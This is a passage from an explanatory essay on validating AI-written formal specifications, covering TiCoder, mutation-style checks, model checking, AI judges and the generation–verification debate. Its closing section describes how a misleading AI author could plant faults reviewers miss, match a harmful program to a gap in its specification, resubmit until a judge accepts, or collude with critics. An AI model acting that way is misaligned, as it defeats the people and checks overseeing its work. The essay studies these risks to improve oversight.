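3. It picks the test that best divides the programs and asks the user about it, for example whether "aa_bb_cc" should give the answer "true".
4. The user answers yes or no, or says that the function need not handle this input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer and picks the next question.

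If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test's score is

```
score  =  min(p, f) / max(p, f)
```

A test that splits ten programs evenly scores 1, and one that splits them nine to one scores 0.11. An even split halves the number of programs whichever answer the user gives, so three such tests can reduce eight programs to one. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0, so a misreading that they all share may never come up.

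Researchers compared two versions of TiCoder with an ordinary coding assistant in an experiment with 15 developers. One version accepted only yes-or-no answers, and the other also let developers supply the correct result. TiCoder raised the developers' accuracy from 40% to 84%, and they reported significantly less mental effort when using it.

Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated users who always answered correctly, by taking the answers from a reference program. After at most five questions, the share of problems whose top-ranked program was correct had risen by about 46 percentage points, averaged across four AI models and two benchmarks. The models included GPT-4 and are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on short problems, so TiCoder would probably help them less. Real users make mistakes, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some tests are too intricate for a user to judge.

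A user's answers can also test a specification, but they may not test the part that is wrong. Lahiri gives an example in which TiCoder asks about a request to find the elements that two lists share:

| Lists | Proposed result | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | No |

The user evidently wants each shared number once. The faulty specification that GPT-4 wrote for this task is consistent with both answers, since it allows 2, 3 and its ban on repeats rules out 2, 2. But it also allows the empty list. TiCoder's questions cover points on which plausible programs differ, and no plausible program returns an empty list here. Such questions are good at revealing ambiguous requests but much worse at revealing requirements missing from a specification.

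### Correct and altered results

To find a missing requirement, somebody has to show the specification a wrong result and see whether it objects. Lahiri's test with altered results does this, and he built a tool that runs it in Dafny. In outline, GPT-4's specification and its repair are:

```
GPT-4's version:  for every x,  x is in result  →  x is in both lists
repaired:         for every x,  x is in result  ↔  x is in both lists
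both versions:    no number occurs twice in result
```

For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right result is 4, 5. Lahiri's tool replaces the program with a stand-in that always returns 4, 5 for these lists, and Dafny proves that this result meets the specification. When the tool changes the result to 6, the proof fails, because 6 is not in the second list. When it changes the result to only 4, or only 5, the proof succeeds, which exposes the error in the specification. With the repaired specification, returning only 4 fails, because 5 is in both lists. The tool needs no real program, so a team can run this check before writing one.

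GPT-4's version scored 0.6, meaning it rejected 60% of the altered results. That score depends heavily on how the tool alters lists. The tool either drops a number or inserts a random one, and the faulty version accepts every removal and rejects every insertion. It would have received a perfect score if the tool had only inserted numbers, and 0 if the tool had only removed them.

Lahiri applied the tool to 64 specifications from a collection of 153 that people had already labelled strong, weak or wrong. With a few exceptions, the strong ones scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below. Besides the shared-elements specification, at least two others labelled strong were too loose. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept a million for the list 1, 2, 3.

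Testing a specification against correct results exposes wrong requirements, and testing it against altered results exposes missing requirements and postconditions that hold trivially. But people have to supply the correct results, and they sometimes make mistakes. In Lahiri's collection, several specifications appeared to reject a right answer because someone had miscopied the answer. One test listed the cube of 5 as 25. An altered result may also still be correct. Lahiri notes that 5, 4 is as good an answer as 4, 5 when order doesn't matter, so a tool that swapped the numbers would wrongly penalize a specification that accepts both.

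The tool could not handle the other 89 specifications. Some failed only because the tool reads Dafny files in a simple way. Others used recursive definitions, such as a count of the true values in a list, which Dafny does not unfold far enough to evaluate on a particular list.

### Altered programs

Random changes to a result may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make. A faulty program supplies more realistic ones. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example in which the task is to find the last position at which a list goes down, or to answer −1 if it never does. The specification that one AI model wrote most often comes to this:

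```
wrong:    r = −1,
          or r is the last position where the list goes down
correct:  r = −1 and the list never goes down,
          or r is the last position where the list goes down
```

Suppose a programmer writes a loop that stops one step early, so it never compares the second number with the first. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the program answers −1, although the list goes down from 6 to 0. The wrong specification accepts this answer and the correct one rejects it.

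Faulty programs can be used to test a specification in two ways. One is to run them and check whether the specification rejects their results, as Dai and colleagues did. In their harder set of problems, 1,618 of the 2,587 faulty programs were real wrong answers that people had submitted. The other is to try to verify a faulty program against the specification, as Ji did to find omissions in the specifications of Diem and s2n. If the proof succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out the fault. A failed proof is weaker evidence that it does, because the verifier may have missed a proof that exists, so this method can make a specification look stricter than it is.

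Testing specifications against altered programs reveals which ones are vacuous or missing requirements, and AI systems write many of these. Dai and colleagues cite a study of conditions that GPT-5 wrote in Python for short problems. Of the conditions that accepted the correct program's results, only 39.5% rejected every faulty program.

The method is poor at detecting wrong requirements. If a program and its specification contain the same error, as in HACL*, most changes to the program will still make it violate the specification, so the specification will appear sound. People also have to decide whether a change that doesn't violate the specification matters. For example, replacing a stable sort with an unstable one leaves the proof of a sorting specification intact, which is a problem only for users who rely on stability.

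### Checking that a specification can fail

Looking for a vacuous specification takes no sample results and no program. A solver can search for two things:

```
an input that satisfies the precondition
an input that satisfies the precondition, with a result that breaks the postcondition
```

If either does not exist, the specification is vacuous. The second search would have caught the error in Chapar's check of the photo, because a post that contains the word "Uploaded" is never empty.

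A specification can pass both tests and still be nearly vacuous. The conditions of the faulty theorem about fair games can be met, but only by a game in which nobody wins or loses anything, so a solver would find that game and report no problem. A better test is an ordinary case that the theorem ought to cover, such as betting one euro on the toss of a coin. The winnings are not known before the toss, so this game fails the faulty condition and exposes the mistake. The person choosing the case needs to know what a typical one looks like, but doesn't need to notice anything odd about the formula.

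The tests also fail to detect ordinary omissions. A sorting specification that requires only ascending order passes them, because the result 3, 1, 2 violates it.

### Results that the specification allows

Given an input and its correct result, a solver can also search for a different result that the specification allows. If the specification requires only that results be in ascending order, then for the input 3, 1, 2 the solver might return the empty list or 1, 2. A user would easily see that either is wrong. With the full sorting specification, the solver finds no second result, which proves that the specification allows only the correct result for this input.

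This resembles the search for a losing plan that many participants in the capture-the-flag experiments failed to carry out, except that a machine does the searching. Asking the solver for any allowed result would be less useful, because it might return 1, 2, 3, which would encourage the user to approve the specification. If a specification is deliberately loose, the user has to decide whether to accept each alternative, and there may be thousands.

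For systems that change over time, a model checker does a similar job. It explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If some sequence of states breaks a rule, the checker returns that sequence as a counterexample. Engineers at Bosch, the car parts manufacturer, use model checkers to compare specifications with each other. They divide a requirement on a whole system into requirements on its components, and the model checker looks for a sequence in which every component meets its requirements but the whole system fails to meet its own.

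In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, of whom 30 found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications. One pointed out that the contradiction between "x < 10" and "x > 20" is easy to recognise, but not if one of them uses another name for x and the link between the names is somewhere else. A safety engineer wrote of temporal formulas that "you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

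Counterexamples can be hard to read too, because they list the values of many variables at every step. Kaleeswaran and colleagues built a tool that explains them by naming the conflicting components, stating their requirements in restricted English and marking the step where something goes wrong. Thirteen engineers first worked with a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, then with an explained counterexample for an electronic steering system.

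| Engineers, out of 13 | Raw output | Explained counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Named all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Named all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Felt confident that they understood the inconsistency | 6 | 13 |

With the explanation, 11 engineers also gave the right reason for the conflict and nine proposed a correct fix.

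Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Kaleeswaran and colleagues acknowledged in their plan for the study, *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), that a design without a control group is not a true experiment. They chose it because few engineers in the company knew formal methods. On the other hand, the steering system was harder, and the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output to make the comparison fairer. Four engineers named only some of the inconsistent specifications, even though the explanation listed them.

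A model checker finds conflicts between requirements but doesn't determine which requirement is wrong. The steering system has two channels so that one can take over from the other, and its top-level requirement was that the primary channel always leads. In the counterexample, the primary channel becomes passive, and an engineer has to decide whether it should have kept leading or whether the requirement is too strict. The model checker also reports nothing if the requirements on the system and its components agree with each other but all omit the same danger. Bosch's engineers translate the original requirements into formal ones by hand, and this check can't detect a mistake in the translation unless the mistake causes a conflict.

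### Translating the formula back into prose

An AI system can translate a formula into English so that a person can compare the translation with the original request. For the wrong specification above, an accurate translation would be "the answer is −1, or the last position where the list goes down". An attentive reader might ask why −1 is always allowed. This check depends on an accurate translation and a careful reader, and Kaufman and Murali found that English explanations didn't make programmers more accurate overall.

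Some researchers have automated the comparison by having an AI system translate the formula into English and then back into a formula, and using a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. But if the specification is wrong and the translations are accurate, the formulas will still match. The check mainly tests the translations, because it never compares the formula with the original request. It can weed out formulas whose meaning is lost in translation, which may happen more often to confused formulas than to correct ones.

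### Writing the specification twice

Comparing two specifications that an AI system wrote separately does involve going back to the request, but an AI system tends to repeat its mistakes. For the task about the descending list, one model wrote 30 specifications. Eight had the same mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a wrong specification.

Dai and colleagues try to make repetition less likely by having the AI system express the task in two specially built languages:

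1. An AI system writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two small languages. It cuts in different places for each language, so that none of the ten has the same structure in both.
3. The AI system writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the method accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one in the other language.

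For example, one language might express "if A then B" using a ready-made phrase "if A then …", while the other has separate words for "if … then", A and B. The AI system has to assemble the condition differently in each language.

They tested the method on 161 short programming problems from HumanEval+ and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, with the Qwen model's extended reasoning both on and off. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every right result and rejected every faulty program. Averaged over the three settings, the results were:

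| Method | Short problems: accepted specifications that were correct | Short problems answered | Harder problems: accepted specifications that were correct | Harder problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every specification | 32% | | 19% | |
| Translate into English and back | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Choose the most common version | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Require agreement between two languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

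Requiring agreement gives the best specifications on average, but usually gives none at all. Giving none is partly the right outcome, because the AI system's first specifications included a correct one for only 39% of the short problems and 13% of the harder ones. The other methods must therefore often have accepted a wrong specification. Translation into English and back did slightly better than the two languages in one setting, on the short problems with extended reasoning.

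Even with agreement, about four in ten accepted specifications failed the correctness test. Many of these failures are of a less dangerous kind, in which the specification rejects a right result. Such an error tends to be noticed, because a correct program then fails its proof. Accepted specifications that passed every right result rejected on average 98.6% of faulty programs for the short problems and 96.2% for the harder ones. Most of the failures on the short problems therefore came from specifications that rejected a right result or that the solver couldn't evaluate in time.

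Mistakes still get through because the versions in both languages come from the same ten specifications. The method accepted a wrong specification in 39% of its 216 failures, and in most of those cases none of the ten was correct. Using two languages does make shared mistakes less common. Two wrong specifications were equivalent 21.9% of the time when they were written in different languages, compared with 25.2% when the AI system wrote both in ordinary logic. For the harder problems, using two languages lowered the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. The method also used about 1.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI models process, as choosing the most common version.

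Disagreement between the languages can be as useful as agreement. One problem is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The problem statement doesn't cover the case where the first word is empty. In one language, eight of the ten specifications required the answer "no" for an empty word, while in the other, all ten required "yes". Of the 22 usable specifications in ordinary logic, 13 required "yes" and two required "no", so a vote would have picked "yes" without anyone noticing that there was a choice. A user can make that choice in a few seconds, but only once the question has been raised.

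Both versions start from the same request, so if the request omits something the user wants, both will probably omit it, and the solver will prove them equivalent.

### One rule for many specifications

For some tasks, a fixed rule can generate the specifications, so nobody has to write or audit each one. When someone translates a program into another language, for example, the rule is that the new version should behave like the old one. A person can audit that rule once and apply it to every program.

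Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, describes a large-scale example. AI systems translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, another volume of the Software Foundations series, from Rocq into Lean. For each statement, a program called rocq-dove used the Rocq text to generate a specification requiring the translation to be equivalent to the original. An AI system then wrote the Lean version, another tool converted it back into Rocq so that both were in the same language, and the AI system proved them equivalent. A grading program checked that each proof was valid, proved the specified theorem and used no extra assumptions.

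The AI systems handled 97% of the statements without help. People solved six of the hardest in about 15 hours, and the AI systems then finished the rest. The proofs of equivalence would come to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of original text, but nobody has to read them. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole project would have taken people 2.75 years by hand. The 15 hours don't include designing the rule, which a team would also have to audit before relying on the translations.

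The rule is harder to get right than it sounds. Two types of data are equivalent if a program can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. Applied to statements, this would make any two true statements equivalent, because a proof of one can always stand in for a proof of the other. "1 = 1" would then be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore requires the parts to match as well. In outline:

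```
too weak:  the translation of F(A) is any statement equivalent to F(A)
stronger:  the translation of F(A) is F′(A′), where A′ matches A, and
           F′(C′) is equivalent to F(C) for every matching pair C and C′
```

If F(A) states that compiler A is correct, then F′ must hold for exactly the same compilers as F. "1 = 1" doesn't qualify because it is true for every compiler, correct or not.

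Theorem Labs also had to close a loophole. If the Rocq text assumes that the real numbers exist and lists their properties without constructing them, a translator could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty set but keep the assumption that they are not empty. Anything can be proved from this contradiction, including that every translation is correct. The grading program has a separate check for this. An auditor of the rule would need to think of such tricks, and a mistake could affect all 1,276 specifications. The auditor also has to trust the tool that converts Lean into Rocq.

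A correct translation rule makes it unnecessary to read each translated specification, but it preserves any errors in the original. If a Rocq definition of "sorted" lacks its range restriction, a faithful Lean translation will lack it too. Auditors therefore check the source text instead, which is an advantage if many people have already read or used it.

Theorem Labs also expects the approach to work for optimizing and reorganizing programs, which should leave their behaviour unchanged. It argues that, in large programs, much of the work on new features also preserves the behaviour of existing ones, so the new specifications follow easily from the old. It offers no measurements for this. A rule about preserving behaviour would not catch a new feature that leaves all the old behaviour intact but does the wrong thing.

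## Whether judging a specification is easier than writing one

Theorem Labs could generate its specifications from a rule because the Rocq originals already existed. Most software has no such original, so a person or an AI system has to write the specification from a request in ordinary language. If an AI system writes it, a person still has to judge it, so using the AI system saves work only if judging a specification is easier than writing one.

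Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing something and judging whether it is good the generation–verification gap. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but is trivial to check. For specifications the gap has to be fairly wide to be useful, because some of the AI system's attempts will be wrong. Let G be the hours a person needs to write a correct specification, J the hours needed to judge one, and c the share of the AI system's specifications that are correct. A person who rejects every wrong specification and asks for another will judge 1/c of them on average, so

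```
asking an AI system saves time when   J / c  <  G
```

If three in four generated specifications are correct, judging one saves time only if it takes less than three quarters as long as writing one, and if only one in four is correct, the limit falls to a quarter. This calculation also assumes that the person never approves a wrong specification, but people in the reading experiments often did.

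### One counterexample is enough

A judge can reject a specification without understanding all of it. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use the example of finding the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list. Positions count from 0, and the answer is −1 if k is not there. One of their faulty specifications comes to this:

```
if the answer is −1:   k is nowhere in the list
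otherwise:             k is at the position given
```

For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right answer is 1, but this specification also accepts 3. A program can confirm that the specification accepts 3, and anyone who has read the request can see that 3 is wrong. That one case is enough to reject the specification, whereas its writer had to get every case right.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a method for translating requests into temporal logic that relies on judging being easier than writing. Panels of AI judges look at one sequence of events at a time and decide whether the request allows it. The paper argues that this is a smaller and clearer task than writing the whole formula.

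Writers also face obstacles that judges don't. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) examined 156 specifications by three leading AI models of late 2025 that had failed to compile in Rocq. In 45% of them, the model had confused types, for example by treating two kinds of whole number as interchangeable. Rocq detects such mistakes automatically, so a judge never has to look for them. People, too, make fewer mistakes translating formulas into English than translating English into formulas.

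A second AI system can help the judge. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects people to struggle to evaluate a large AI-written codebase because it may contain many subtle bugs. But if another AI system points out a possible bug, he says, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. The same should hold for a reported gap in a specification, such as the answer 3 above.

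### Why approving is harder than rejecting

A finished Sudoku or Lean proof contains all the evidence that it is right, but a specification does not. Dai and colleagues point out that no program can check whether a specification matches the user's intent, because only the user knows that intent.

Tests can stand in for the intent, but it is easy to have too few. As Agarwal and colleagues added more tests and more varied ones, fewer AI-written specifications passed. Some of the most useful tests came from Codeforces, a programming competition site where entrants try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, known as hacks. The hacks exposed faults that the site's official tests had missed. A motivated rival had to think of the awkward input, but a computer could then confirm the fault. The Wi-Fi attack followed the same pattern over a longer period. Specialists can follow it easily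 once they have read about it, but it came twelve years after the proof.

Writing a specification also forces people to decide what they want. Someone who writes "the first position where k occurs" has thought about lists with repeated numbers, but someone who reads "a position where k occurs" may never think of them, since the phrase contains nothing false to alert the reader. When Dodds asked his clients whether some behaviour should be allowed, they had often never considered it, and they would have been no better placed to notice that an AI system had decided for them. Miranda suspects that knowing what we want may be the one part of the work that people can't hand over. He adds that shallow reading remains a problem even when the text is short.

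### Wentworth's claim and the replies

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people have drawn too broad a lesson from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, which suggests that checking is easier than solving. But that comparison covers only problems that are easy to check in the first place. Wentworth offers a problem outside the class:

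```
write a program that eventually stops:            trivial
decide whether a given program eventually stops:  no method works for every program
```

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a judge doesn't have to settle every case. He compared the problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it. He also gave everyday examples, such as that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one.

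A person judging specifications could adopt this rule and reject any specification that is hard to follow, even if it might be correct. Another commenter described a version of the rule that websites already use. Most don't let users enter raw HTML, because it is hard to tell whether it is harmless, and accept a simpler format instead. Restricted English and tables could make specifications easier to check in the same way. Neither would help with the faulty search specification, which is clear but incomplete.

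Wentworth answered that verification is hard when the verifier has to be right about every input, especially when an adversary picks the input. He thinks reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software. He said this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. He added that a correct claim that a flaw exists is usually easy to check, so AI systems could help people oversee other AI systems.

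One commenter objected that an AI system that keeps reporting flaws gives people something to fix, but never a reason to believe that none are left. Another suggested separating the claim that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one from the claim that spotting an important example is harder than confirming that it is important. This commenter thought both claims were likely to be true.

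These claims support the view that rejecting a specification is easier than writing one, since a person with a counterexample can reject a specification with much less effort than it takes to write a correct one. They leave it doubtful that approving a specification is easier, because a reviewer who has found no counterexample has to decide whether they looked hard enough, and the writer faces much the same question.

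In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that he and Christiano differ over whether verifying solutions is generally easy. Christiano's argument in the earlier exchange requires only that judging be easier than writing. An auditor also needs judging to be reliable, and it can be easier than writing but still go wrong too often to rely on.

### How well AI systems write specifications

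Yang and colleagues tested six models on 164 short programming problems. Each model received a description of the problem and a correct Python program, and had to write a specification in Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the right results, about 756 per problem on average. It also tried to prove that the specification accepted any of ten wrong results. Gemini did best, with 28% of its specifications passing both stages, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.2%.

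These figures are a poor guide to how many specifications were right, because a failed proof may mean only that the prover wasn't good enough. Experts had written and cross-checked their own specifications for the same problems, and these did hardly better:

| Out of 164 specifications | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to accept one right result | 100 | 124 |
| Proved to accept every right result tested | 46 | 50 |

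For 29 problems, both the experts' specification and at least one model's passed. Gemini could prove the two equivalent in only nine of these, and in 17 it could not prove that either implied the other. So even with an expert's specification to compare against, Gemini often couldn't determine whether the model's was right.

Agarwal and colleagues checked specifications without proofs by turning them into programs and running them on tests. They gave AI agents 581 competition problems, along with the Verus verifier and some sample tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every hidden test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models for 21.5% to 25.5%. The models often failed on problems for which they could already write correct code. The true success rates are probably somewhat lower, since adding tests kept revealing more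 faults. If the measured rates are about right, a person who relied on one of the other leading models would save time only if judging a specification took less than about half as long as writing one.

Results for TLA+ are much worse but harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four prompting methods. With the best method, 8.6% of attempts passed a model checker. No attempts passed with the other three methods, but the paper attributes this to problems such as missing modules, which are weak evidence of whether the models understood the task.

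### How well AI systems judge them

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a test of AI judges from 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Some statements are faithful to the requirement and others contain a deliberate fault. About a third of the pairs contain an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as adding "and true", to keep judges from doing well just by noticing which statements were edited.

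The table shows the average of two rates: the share of faithful statements that the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected. Guessing would score 50%. The judge was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller model wrote any English descriptions it read.

| What the judge saw | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement and the formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
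| The same, with a list of harmless edits and typical faults | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| The requirement, the formal text and an English description of it | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| The requirement and the English description only | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Amster and colleagues did not show the requirement to the model that wrote the description, because they expect a model that has just read "sort a list" to assume that the specification describes sorting. When they showed it the requirement, scores fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which fits their explanation but suggests that the effect is small.

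Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the version with descriptions caught 88.4% of the faults, while the judge given the formal text and the list caught 95.9%. An auditor who cares most about missed faults might therefore prefer the second method, despite its lower average. The advantage of the descriptions also shrank with stronger judges and almost vanished for the strongest one tested.

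The faults may also be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make. In Isabelle, 285 of the 310 faulty statements are the negation of the correct one, which an AI system trying to get it right would rarely write. Agarwal and colleagues tried an AI judge on specifications written by AI agents, and it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

*ReForm* (2025) had experts label 859 Lean statements as faithful or not, and AI judges were wrong about 14% of them. The same experts found errors in the human-written statements of two collections, 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* had reported discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the problems in miniF2F. The two audits may have used different versions of miniF2F or counted different things as errors, but a gap that large suggests that people also disagree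 about which statements are faithful.

An 80% score for judging and a 78% score for writing don't show that the two tasks are about equally hard, because guessing gives a right answer half the time in judging but almost never in writing. To measure the gap, researchers would need to have the same people or models write and judge specifications for the same problems, and to record how long each task took and how many errors remained.

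### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

If one judge misses 26% of faulty specifications, two such judges whose mistakes are independent will both miss about 7%. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that panels of AI judges from different model families reduce the bias of any single model. But Dai and colleagues note that even different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge will usually help less than this calculation suggests. The double-formalization check has the same weakness.

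Some shared mistakes come from gaps in the request, such as one problem statement's failure to cover the empty word. A judge who only compares the specification with the request is unlikely to see these mistakes. Because Agarwal and colleagues' tests didn't come from anyone's reading of the specification, they could catch faults that an AI judge had missed. Each problem had its own tests, some of which rivals had written to break real programs.

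A proof isn't an independent check on a specification either, and in mathematics, keeping only the statements that can be proved can favour mistaken ones. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Lean statements of competition problems and two smaller models tried to prove them. An automatic method then flagged the proved statements that seemed unfaithful to the original problems. It flagged between 6% and 10% of them for MATH-500, a set of problems on which the provers often succeeded, and between 25% and 88% for AIME, a much harder competition, depending on the year and the prover. The AIME figures come from only a few proofs.

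The difference has a simple explanation. If w is the share of statements that are wrong, and the prover succeeds on a share a of the right statements and a share b of the wrong ones, then

```
share of proved statements that are wrong  =  w × b / (w × b + (1 − w) × a)
```

Suppose that 10% of the statements are wrong and the prover can prove half of those. If it can also prove half of the right statements, 10% of its proofs are of wrong statements. If the problems are so hard that it can prove only 1% of the right statements, but still half of the wrong ones, the share rises to about 85%. So the harder the problem, the more reason an auditor has to suspect that a proved statement is wrong.

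### Who audits 1,200 theorems

In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, describes a system in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems about it in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in the software of a drone autopilot.

People can benefit from the bugs without auditing the theorems, because an engineer can check a reported bug against the code. The theorems matter for claims that some part of the software is correct. The agents chose what to specify as well as how to prove it, so somebody has to confirm that a theorem means what it seems to mean before anyone relies on such a claim.

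The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment judged ten postconditions in 45 to 60 minutes. At that pace, reading 1,200 theorems would take 90 to 120 hours. Suppose that 60 of the theorems, or 5%, are faulty. The table estimates what an audit would find if the auditors did as well as those programmers, and if they did as well as the version of claimcheck that used only descriptions did on Lean:

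| Auditor | Faulty theorems caught, out of 60 | Correct theorems rejected, out of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 29 | 296 |
| claimcheck | 53 | 144 |

The estimate for claimcheck is probably too optimistic, because it is based on artificial faults. Even so, an AI judge could cut the theorems a team has to read to about 200, though it would miss several faulty ones. The team could also audit only the theorems it intends to rely on, since Lean checks those that serve only as steps in proving others.

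People could also audit a random sample. If they audited 60 of the 1,200 theorems and found no faults, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all the theorems, or about 60, were faulty. This conclusion is valid only if they recognised every fault in the sample.

### An honest author and a misleading one

These estimates assume that the author is honest but fallible, as did the earlier calculation of how much an approval is worth. This means that the author's mistakes don't depend on what readers are likely to miss. An author trying to mislead readers would choose mistakes they were likely to miss, so the readers' approval would be little or no evidence that the specification was right.

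A sample can give a fair picture of an honest author's work and still be unlikely to include a single planted fault. If one of 1,200 theorems contained the fault, a random sample of 60 would have a 5% chance of including that theorem.

A misleading author that writes both the program and the specification has a further advantage, because it can make their errors match. To get a harmful program to pass, it can omit from the specification exactly the requirement that the program violates. The proof is then valid, and the specification may be clear, short and true of the program. De Moura's argument that a proof protects people even from a malicious AI system therefore holds only if somebody else wrote the specification or has found all its gaps.

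An AI system could behave like a misleading author without intending to deceive. If its developers train it to win a judge's approval, the training rewards wrong specifications that the judge fails to catch as much as correct ones. People often approve a rule after imagining one good outcome that it allows, so such training could favour specifications that bring good outcomes to mind. None of the experiments with human readers tested specifications that had been optimized to win approval.

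Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge accepts 26% of faulty specifications, and an author keeps submitting new faulty ones until one gets through, then

```
chance that at least one of n faulty specifications gets through  =  1 − 0.74^n
```

The chance that the judge wrongly accepts at least one specification is 78% after five attempts and 95% after ten, if its mistakes are independent across attempts. A team can limit this risk by counting rejections and becoming more suspicious as they accumulate. An honest author who has misunderstood the request may also be rejected several times, but a clearer explanation of the request should help.

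Christiano proposed having other AI systems look for flaws and letting people judge what they report. He expected people to recognise a hidden flaw once somebody pointed it out, and asked for counterexamples. Wentworth replied that people mostly wouldn't notice such counterexamples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that he had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognise those attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. He also argued that such disputes can be settled in software, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

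If a critic claims that a specification allows a bad result, a solver can often check whether it does, and the user then has to decide only whether that result is acceptable. This protects the user from a misleading author as long as some critic finds the gap and doesn't collude with the author. A critic that shares the author's training might miss the gap or collude.
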